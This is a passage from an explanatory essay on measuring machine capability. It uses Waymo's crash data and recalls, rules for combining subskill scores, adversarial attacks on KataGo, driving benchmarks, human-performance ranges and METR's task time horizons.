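The human rate also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with alert drivers as well, but nobody records how many miles people drive while alert. The 82% is therefore the cars' advantage over the present mix of drivers, and their advantage over a careful driver is probably smaller.

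The independent IIHS study covered about 50 million miles. Its researchers couldn't use every crash report because driverless-car companies must report even tiny bumps. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, they judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors, which don't have to publish their mileage.

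Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that the taxis spend more of their time on slow streets, where a collision is less likely to hurt anyone. Some of the reduction in injuries may come from that rather than from better driving.

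Waymo also breaks its figures down by type of crash. The table covers injury crashes over 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| With a motorcycle | 38 | 6 | −84% |
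| Sideways contact between vehicles | 57 | 11 | −81% |
| Following an earlier collision | 46 | 19 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 139 | 73 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about one in six of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. The count includes crashes in which someone else drove into the back of a Waymo, and the table doesn't separate these from the rest, so the difference doesn't show that the cars are bad at keeping their distance. A driverless car can avoid most collisions at intersections by driving carefully, but it has much less influence over an inattentive driver behind it.

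Types of crash are therefore not the same as skills. Getting through an intersection safely requires noticing other vehicles, predicting what they will do and braking in time. A 96% reduction is good evidence that Waymo's cars have no serious weakness in any skill that ordinary intersections require. It is much weaker evidence of how they handle an intersection where a police officer is directing traffic instead of the lights.

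### Hand signals and closed lanes

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo taxi reached such an intersection, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which draws on the company's recall filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

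The car had recognised the signal and obeyed it, but it stopped treating the instruction as valid once it could no longer see the person who gave it. These are separate subskills, much like reading a chessboard and keeping track of it blindfold. ByteDance's model also did far worse at the second. The car would have scored full marks on a test that only checked whether it stops for an officer.

The Vietnamese newspaper report *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from Tiền Phong, says this is the only crash Waymo has linked to the fault. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

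Closed freeway lanes have proved harder to fix. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quoted its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, at the time as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". For most freeway miles, a car holds its lane and keeps a safe distance. But one of Waymo's engineering directors warned that higher speeds make freeway collisions more severe, and that construction and police activity on freeways can differ from what the cars meet in cities.

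Both of these caused trouble within a year. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones. In June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen such cases (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

On 5 November, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an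 "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for hand signals and one for closed lanes, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane filing includes eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, plus the three on 9 November. The day after filing, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes.

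In Michon's terms, the cars' operational skills seem to have been fine. Tiền Phong reports that a car could keep driving at high speed after entering a closed lane, which takes accurate steering. The weakness was in their tactical skills, because they didn't reliably recognize when cones, a patrol car or a construction vehicle had closed a lane.

Waymo's vehicles have had similar difficulty with stopped school buses. The company recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is investigating whether the software update worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other problems, including taxis that drove into flooded streets and others that shut down during a power outage in San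 Francisco.

Waymo's safety figures are consistent with California's ban. The 82% reduction applies only to city streets, and including freeways wouldn't have changed it much, since none of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision.

### What a crash rate leaves out

McKnight and Adams noted in 1970 that accident records are a poor guide to how well someone drives. Accidents also depend on road conditions, how much a person drives and how strictly the local police enforce the law. Even if a driving course really improved someone's record, you couldn't tell from the record which part of the course had helped. Waymo's adjustments deal with only some of these problems, particularly the amount and location of driving.

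Waymo's cars travel only on roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities in Quartz's analysis gets significant snow, so the results contain almost no evidence about winter driving. An ordinary US licence lets a person drive on an unfamiliar mountain road in a blizzard, though many licence holders would do it badly.

A company can also suspend service in conditions its cars handle poorly. Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas when its taxis kept entering flooded streets. That was sensible, and knowing when not to drive is a useful strategic skill, but such pauses keep some of the most difficult miles out of the statistics.

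When a Waymo car has trouble interpreting a scene, it can request advice from remote staff, although the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. The crash rate measures how well the cars and staff do together, so it doesn't show how often the software would have handled those scenes without help.

Some failures harm people without a collision. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must send to the government, because the reporting order covers crashes.

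An average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. A fault that caused one extra injury crash every 10 million miles would add about 27 crashes over 271 million miles. Yet Waymo's rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 80%. Fatal crashes are rarer still, and *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, says that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough to analyse them separately.

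For rare situations, counting encounters makes more sense than counting miles. Eleven closed-lane incidents in six weeks could be a high or low failure rate, depending on how many closures the cars passed correctly. A fair comparison would also need the failure rate for human drivers, who sometimes drive into closed lanes too.

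## How do separate skills combine into one score?

Waymo's cars rarely crash at ordinary intersections, but several have driven into closed freeway lanes. Giving their driving one score requires a rule for combining skills, including how much weight to give the handling of closed lanes. Two reasonable rules can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

### Three rules and a worked example

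Suppose a task draws on three subskills, and a system succeeds at them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. There are three common ways to turn these into one score:

- Weighted average: w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where the weights add up to 1. This rule is called compensatory, because a high score can offset a low one.
- Product: p₁ × p₂ × p₃. This rule is conjunctive, because it gives the chance that all three subskills succeed, provided that their failures are independent.
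- Minimum: the smallest of the three probabilities. Only the weakest subskill counts.

System A succeeds 90% of the time at each of three subskills. System B succeeds 99% of the time at two of them and 72% at the third.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Product | 0.729 | 0.706 |
| Minimum | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| Average, weights of 50%, 49% and 1% | 0.900 | 0.987 |

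The last row applies if each situation requires only one subskill and B's weak one is needed 1% of the time. B's score is then 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.72, or 0.987. Neither system changes from row to row, yet they tie under one rule, A leads under two, and B leads under the other. So a ranking depends on the rule and the mix of situations as well as on the systems.

The mix of situations also affects the product. A trip with 100 situations in those same proportions would fail if the system mishandled any of them. A's probability of completing the trip is 0.90¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. B's is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.72, or about 27%. B is far more likely to complete this trip, even though A was more likely to succeed when the task needed each subskill once.

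Scores can also change when a researcher divides the same skills differently. Suppose B's weak subskill is split into two steps, each with a success rate of about 0.85, which still gives 0.72 for the pair. B's overall product stays at 0.706, but its equal-weight average rises to 0.92, ahead of A's, and its minimum rises to 0.85.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fourati (2025), puts all three rules into one formula, the generalised mean. For n scores, it is ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p). The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product) as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. System A scores 0.90 at every setting. System B scores 0.90 at p = 1, 0.89 at p = 0 and 0.88 at p = −1, and its score approaches 0.72 as p falls towards minus infinity.

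Fourati applied the formula to a profile of GPT-5 over ten broad abilities, such as mathematics and visual processing. The ordinary average was 58% and the geometric mean was given as 16%. GPT-5 scored zero at storing long-term memories, which makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a millionth to get a nonzero result. Replacing it with a thousandth would have doubled the 16%.

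Nothing in the formula determines which value of p is right. That depends on how a task uses the skills.

### Making up for a weakness within one attempt

A weighted average can describe skills that make up for each other or skills that apply in separate situations. In the last row of the table, B's strengths don't help it in the situations it handles badly, but it doesn't face many of them. In a chess engine, search can make up for poor judgement in choosing a single move.

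Test designers model that kind of compensation with item response theory, which estimates people's skills and the difficulty of questions from a record of right and wrong answers. A compensatory model adds up a person's skill levels, subtracts the difficulty of the question, and converts the result into a probability:

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the skill levels and d is the difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when skill and difficulty are equal. A non-compensatory model gives each skill its own difficulty, and multiplies the probabilities:

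P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose every difficulty is zero, and one person has 0 in both skills while another has +3 in one and −3 in the other. The compensatory model gives each of them a 50% chance of success. The non-compensatory model gives the first person a 25% chance and the second 4.5%.

*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which takes skill with both fractions and equations, so a learner who has only one of these will fail. A compensatory model is wrong for such questions because it assumes that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. Earlier studies had found that using it anyway gave about the same average error in people's estimated skills as using the right model. But the paper finds that when people are good at one skill and bad at the other, the compensatory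 model substantially underestimates their strong skill, because it attributes some of the failures caused by the weak skill to the strong one. AI systems often have very uneven skills, so the average error understates the problem for them.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested which kind of model fits language models. They gave 1,040 planning questions to eleven models from three families. Some questions asked which actions were possible in a given situation, and others asked whether a goal could ever be reached. The researchers then fitted several statistical models to the answers and checked how well each predicted answers it hadn't seen:

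| Statistical model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One planning ability | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, non-compensatory | 86.1% |

Including two abilities helped only when the model multiplied them. One mostly concerns single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes, while the other concerns what can be reached at all. Larger AI models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second.

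This is evidence for the product rule in planning, though the gain in accuracy is only 1.4 percentage points. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is small by current standards.

### Chess, and opponents who look for the weak spot

The compensatory rule fits the choice of a chess move fairly well, except in positions such as fortresses, where deeper search doesn't help.

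Other parts of chess are closer to conjunctive. A player who runs out of time normally loses even in a good position, and a language model that keeps proposing illegal moves forfeits however good its tactics are. But the product rule is too harsh for ordinary mistakes, because a player who loses a pawn can still win if the opponent blunders later. How much a mistake matters depends on the opponent, and none of the three formulas takes the opponent into account.

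The best evidence on how much opponents matter comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human against ordinary opponents. Yet a program trained solely to beat KataGo won 97% of its games against a 2022 version. It won by leading KataGo into an unusual kind of position whose danger KataGo underestimated. Amateurs can learn to recognise the danger, and a human expert can reproduce the attacks.

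KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, mostly with variations on the original attack. KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move in those games, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman level. More search made attacks less successful, so it partly compensated for the faulty judgement.

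Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at the same high level of search. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. The defenders seem to have learned to handle particular versions of the attack rather than to judge such positions in general.

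As with fortresses in chess, this skill has almost no weight in a rating from ordinary games. An attacker changes the mix of positions by deliberately creating the dangerous ones. If an opponent could always make system B rely on its weak subskill, B would succeed 72% of the time, the same score the minimum rule gives.

The minimum is therefore the right rule against an opponent who can find the weakest skill and force the system to use it. It is too pessimistic when finding the weakness takes substantial resources or the system can avoid situations that expose it. Tseng and colleagues' last attacker needed about a quarter as much computing power to train as the defender. Their results are for Go, so they don't show that the best chess engines have a comparable weakness.

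### Driving, one manoeuvre at a time

Most road users aren't trying to make a driver fail, but a single manoeuvre can still require several skills. At the roadworks in the earlier example, a driver has to notice the cones, understand the worker's sign and steer through the gap. If a car succeeds at each step 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it gets through correctly about 86% of the time.

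Skills often don't fail independently, because fog or low sun can impair several at once. System A succeeds at the whole task 90% of the time if all its skills fail in the same 10% of situations, but only 70% of the time if no two fail together. For B, the range is just 70% to 72%. If a task needs every subskill, and each works as well in the full task as it does separately, the overall success rate can't exceed the lowest individual rate.

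The product also doesn't account for drivers who use caution to compensate for a weak skill. A driver who judges distances badly can leave bigger gaps, and one who notices hazards late can drive more slowly. But caution has limits, since driving slowly past the cones doesn't help a car that has misunderstood the worker's sign.

The natural way to score a whole year of trips is to average performance across situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. Waymo's crash record is this kind of average, so it is more useful for estimating injuries on the same streets than for predicting what will happen at the next closed lane.

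The British driving test combines a limit on total minor faults with automatic failure for worse ones. According to *Driving test faults and your result*, an official guide for learners, a candidate passes with no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. Minor faults of different kinds count toward the same total, so someone who checks the mirrors perfectly has more room for clumsy gear changes. Good driving elsewhere can't make up for a serious or dangerous fault.

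Driving examiners classify faults by how dangerous they are. A candidate who looks before pulling out at a junction, but misjudges an approaching car and makes it slow down, may get a minor fault. Not looking at all is a serious fault. DVSA, which runs the tests, tells examiners in its *Guide to assessment and marking* to ask whether they would fail someone for the fault if the rest of the drive were perfect. Repetition can also turn a minor fault into a serious one, for example if a candidate habitually fails to check the mirrors.

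### How driving benchmarks mix the rules

NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned path through about four seconds of recorded traffic, uses a similar mixture. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give its formula, which in words is:

Score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Causing a collision or leaving the drivable area can reduce the whole score to zero. Among the other three components, a high score on one can offset a low score on another. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) reports that human drivers score 100 on everything except comfort (99.9) and progress (87.5), for a combined score of 94.8.

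However, putting a system's average component scores into the formula doesn't always reproduce its total. PDM-Closed, a reference program in the same list, would get 88.3 this way, but its published score is 89.1. *PlanWAM* (2026) explains that the totals differ because the benchmark applies the formula to each scene before averaging. If a car has a collision and a near miss in the same scene, the collision alone can reduce that scene's score to zero, whereas averaging the components first would count both failures.

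The simulator benchmark Bench2Drive calculates its main driving score by multiplying the percentage of a route completed by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes a route after hitting a pedestrian therefore scores 50, while one that stops safely a third of the way along scores 33, even though few passengers would prefer the first car. The benchmark's separate success rate avoids this problem because it counts only routes without violations.

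One version of the rules also multiplies the score by 0.7 each time a car drives too slowly. A program called Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under that version and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which measure speed separately and allow more time.

Wang and colleagues compared the rankings of eight systems on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90, but SafeDrive, a cautious system, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank on Bench2Drive to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because their Bench2Drive results come from the version that excludes speed from the driving score. The tests also differ in other ways. In particular, small errors can accumulate over a Bench2Drive route but have little time to do so in NAVSIM's four seconds.

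Bench2Drive's scores for separate abilities show the choice of rule changing a verdict on real software. The benchmark's overall figure gives its five abilities equal weight, as *BLUE* (2026), a paper on another driving system, explains. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports what happened when researchers added a new method for scoring possible speeds to an existing system. The results for four of the abilities were:

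| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 97.77% | 77.78% |
| Emergency braking | 91.66% | 75.00% |
| Giving way | 40.00% | 50.00% |
| Traffic signs | 89.47% | 96.84% |
| Average of the four | 79.7% | 74.9% |
| Product of the four | 32.1% | 28.2% |
| Minimum of the four | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The change made the system worse as measured by the average or the product, but better as measured by the minimum. These results don't show whether the new version would be safer on a real street, because the abilities are weighted equally regardless of how often drivers need each one or how much harm a failure would do.

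### Equal averages with different failures

A single score can also hide where a system fails. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical self-driving cars with similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in fog. The other copes fairly well in any weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. An operator could keep the first car at home on foggy days, but no such precaution would prevent the second car's crashes.

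Burnell and colleagues found a real pair of this kind in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs control a simulated animal-like agent. They analysed 68 programs on 99 simple tests of reaching a reward in an open arena. Two programs, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and worse as it became smaller or more distant. Sparklemotion's failures followed no such pattern, and it did much better when the reward was on one side, which should have made no difference.

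Two driving programs can have similar average scores but different strengths. *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) compares a program called SimLingo with a modified version that uses less computing. Across Bench2Drive's five abilities, SimLingo averages 67.0% and the modified version 65.4%. But the modified version succeeds on 69% of overtaking routes, compared with 57% for SimLingo, and is worse at the other four abilities.

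Burnell and colleagues tested whether knowing the pattern helps predict results. They held back a quarter of the competition data and predicted whether each program would pass each test in it. Predictions based only on a program's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time. Adding the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of or behind the agent reduced the error rate to 20.6%.

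They also propose a score that extra easy trials can't inflate, unlike the percentage in Burden's example, which rose with extra small mazes. They sort the trials into a grid by size and distance, calculate a success rate for each cell, and average those rates. Each cell has equal weight no matter how many trials it contains, so extra easy trials don't make their cell count more.

The new score solves the problem of repeated easy trials, but it is still a weighted average. Whoever draws the grid sets the weights, because dividing the short distances into more cells would make them count for more. In the competition data, the new score and the ordinary success rate had a correlation of 0.96, so switching to the new score would have barely changed the ranking. A program's results in each cell are more informative than their average.

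### Predicting a whole task from its parts

All these calculations assume that a system uses a skill as well in a larger task as it does when tested on that skill alone. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues checked this assumption with simulated building blocks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. The researchers tested the component skill separately by asking the model to estimate the height of a single block. Then they predicted how well it should do at the full task:

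1. They took the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's attempts at the full task.
2. They added to each height an error drawn from the model's own results on the separate estimation test.
3. They picked the two blocks that now appeared tallest and recorded the true height of that tower.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

An error in measuring a block's height matters only if it changes which two blocks look tallest. None of the three general formulas would work for this, so the researchers had to simulate how the task uses the skill.

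They then placed the model's actual result on a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means doing as well as predicted. For example, if towers built by choosing at random average 15 cm, the prediction is 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm, the model scores 2/3.

Everitt and colleagues ran this experiment and three others on eight models in March and April 2025. Most models did worse than expected from their separate skills, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which arrangement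 to build.

The shortfall might arise because models get worse as a conversation grows longer. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the component tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although the conversation was at least as long, so length can't explain the whole shortfall.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the gap as a lack of "goal-directedness", meaning the models didn't fully use the abilities they had. The gap could also reflect a missing skill, deciding how much effort to put into each part of a task. A chess player needs a similar skill to manage the clock. In the researchers' records, the models nearly always identified which steps to take, so confusion about the task doesn't fully explain the gap. But on three of the four tasks, the models needed a hint that their first idea might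 not be the best one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, came close to their predicted results when they had to plan an arrangement and then build it. All eight models are now far behind the best, so the gap between predicted and actual results may have changed. The method is still useful because it can distinguish a system that lacks a skill from one that has it but doesn't use it in a larger task.

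## Can human performance serve as a common yardstick for different tasks?

A chess rating and a crash rate have no common unit, but people both play chess and drive, so researchers often compare machines with people. They can measure where a machine falls between beginner and expert on each task. They can also rate each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, then find the longest tasks the machine can handle. Both methods give numbers for very different tasks, though the same number can mean different things from one task to another.

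### How long machines took to overtake people

The human range on a task runs from a beginner to the best human. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, looked up when machines had entered and left this range on several tasks:

| Task | Machines enter the range | Machines leave it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, with a rating of about 800 | 2006, when the top engine's rating passed the top human's | about 49 |
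| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987, when programs beat beginners | 2017, after a win over the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, when programs could beat new players | 2018, with a win over a strong professional | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012, above the median of five untrained people | 2015, above the better of two trained people | 3 |

StarCraft is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows.

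The ranges of human performance on different tasks end in very different places. If they were all equally wide, machines would have improved about 16 times faster at recognising pictures than at chess.

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Other start and end dates are possible, but the crossing took decades on any of those discussed here. The 1957 rating comes from an unsourced diagram in a 1999 book, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts chose the later date to avoid exaggerating the width of the range. The crossing ended when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. Engines would have passed Kasparov's rating earlier if the list's keepers had not cut computer ratings by 100 points in 2000. Using Deep Blue's victory in 1997 as the end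 date would shorten the crossing to 40 years, although winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) had to infer indirectly whether AI had surpassed the best human player. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017, but they played only three games. That October, a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. So if the May version could win at least 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should win more than half. This assumes that a program that beats one opponent will also do well against others, which is usually true in Go but was badly wrong when KataGo played programs trained to exploit it.

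The human range used for StarCraft ends below the best human player. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) treats AI as having crossed that range when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against MaNa, a professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. AlphaStar's rank among human players also depends on whether it may give commands faster than a human hand can. A speed limit would lower its rank without changing its strategic skill.

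The ImageNet range is narrower still. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task with no time limit and got between 74% and 89% right. The upper end of the range is the 5.1% error rate achieved by the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody recognises ImageNet pictures for a living, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after ten years of training. If the upper end of the chess range had been set by the better of two people with a few weeks' practice, machines would have crossed the range much sooner.

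The top of the range of human performance can also change. According to AI Impacts, Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 is probably higher than it would have been without chess engines, because top players learn from them.

The best human drivers are hard to identify. In Waymo's comparison, people have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have one roughly every 27 years. Most drivers therefore go decades without one, and nobody could identify the best from their crash records. Waymo compares its cars with the average of all drivers, which falls somewhere within the human range.

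A machine's position within a range also depends on the scale. The language model Gemini 4 Carbon, at roughly 2130 on the FIDE scale, is nearly two thirds of the way from 800 to Carlsen's peak of 2882. But a player rated 2130 would score only about 1% of the points against Carlsen at his peak, so the model is near the bottom of the range when the scale is points scored against him.

### Why a fast crossing seemed likely

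Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that machines would pass through the human range quickly. Scott Alexander explained Yudkowsky's argument in a 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Measured by the number of neurons, or by the amount of evolution it took to produce the difference, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense compared with the gap between an average person and Einstein, although people tend to imagine all four as evenly spaced. A machine that needed ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore need only a day to get from average person to Einstein.

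Alexander had found this convincing and once cited Go as evidence. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. But in Katja Grace's data, Go programs had improved gradually for many years before that jump, and chess programs had improved over about half a century.

Grace attributes differences in people's ability to harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, large differences between people are weak evidence of how hard it is to build something better than all of them. Alexander thought this didn't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looked far larger than any gap between people.

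He then wondered whether chess is an unnatural use of the brain. A brain that evolved for moving through trees might have to play chess by a slow, roundabout method, which some people manage far better than others. That would make the human range in chess unusually wide. Driving is a problem for this theory. Recognising objects and steering around them is close to what brains evolved to do, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

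He also suggested that a machine may spend little time at human level in any one skill. He thought self-driving cars were already far better than people at reacting quickly and not getting lost, but far worse at dealing with ice or with animals on the road. Their overall performance could then fall within the human range although few of their individual skills did. Similarly, people kept finding ways to exploit chess engines' weaknesses long after Deep Blue.

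### Ten skills that cross at different times

A toy model shows when this explanation works. Suppose a task has ten subskills, and machines take two years to cross the human range, from beginner to expert, on each. They enter the range on a new subskill every four years, starting with the first in year 0 and ending with the tenth in year 36. Their score on each subskill is 0 at beginner level or below, rises steadily across the range, and is 1 at expert level or above.

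The average of the ten scores starts to rise in year 0 and reaches 1 in year 38. The minimum stays at 0 until the last subskill begins to improve in year 36, then reaches 1 two years later. On a task that needs every subskill, the machine would therefore fail for 36 years and then become an expert within two. Its progress would look slow and steady on a task where strengths offset weaknesses, even though each subskill had improved as quickly as Yudkowsky expected.

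The 38-year figure depends on cutting off scores at 0 and 1. Suppose instead that each subskill improves at the same rate before, during and after its time in the human range. In year 19, the first subskill then scores 9.5, the last scores −8.5, and the average is 0.5. The average enters the human range in year 18 and leaves it in year 20, so the crossing again takes two years, because scores far above the range offset those far below it only briefly. If scores are cut off at 1 but not at 0, the crossing takes about 11 years.

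Alexander accepted that machines are superhuman at some subskills and subhuman at others, but he was still surprised that the average falls within the human range so often. This would be a coincidence if scores had no cut-offs, but with cut-offs the average stays in the range as long as some subskills have reached the top cut-off and others are still at the bottom one.

The cut-offs seem reasonable for some driving skills, because a car that already reacts much faster than any person gains little from reacting faster still. They are less plausible for chess engines, whose search kept making them stronger long after it exceeded what any person could do. So the theory explains a slow crossing in driving better than the one in chess, which is the best-documented case.

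Chess may have a simpler explanation, proposed by a Slate Star Codex commenter. Each extra half-move of depth multiplies the number of positions an engine must examine, so even exponential growth in computing power deepens the search at only a steady pace. With good pruning, each extra half-move takes about six times as much work (the square root of 35). If computers double in speed every two years, an engine gains one half-move roughly every five years. At that rate, a machine could take decades to cross the human range with a single skill, without any others lagging behind.

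Alexander also considered that the human range might be wide. If mice scored 10 on some universal scale of intelligence, chimpanzees 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, a machine would make most of its progress between the level of the worst human and that of the best. He thought this explained the data very well but was shocked by what it implied about people.

### Only close contests attract attention

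Several commenters thought there was no mystery, because people only compare humans and computers at tasks where both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest at compiling spreadsheets, because the computers would win easily, or at charming voters, because the computers would lose. "Computer" was once a human job title, and machines overtook those workers at arithmetic so quickly that nobody charted their progress.

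This is a good answer to Alexander's doubt about why machines are so often near human level. But as another commenter pointed out, it doesn't explain why machines take so long to pass through that level. Choosing chess because the contest was close can't have made chess engines improve more slowly.

But it can make slow crossings look more typical than they are. Suppose tasks enter the human range at a steady rate, and machines take two years to cross that range on half of them and 40 years on the other half. At any moment, about 95% of the tasks in the range would be slow ones, because the fast ones leave sooner. AI Impacts' list is short, and most of its tasks are games that people had followed closely for decades. The list shows that slow crossings happen, but not how common they are. Measuring that would require a representative sample of all tasks, and one commenter noted that nobody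 knows how to draw one.

### Working time as a measure of difficulty

To use human working time, researchers only need to time people who can do each task, whereas the human range requires both a beginner and an expert. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced a measure based on working time, called the time horizon, in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

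METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes an average of the successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. METR found an average β of about 0.6 on its tasks, which means that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% success would be about 24 minutes.

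A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take two hours for someone new to the job, such as a freelancer, rather than someone who has known the project for years. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample. The sample is certainly unusual, since most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

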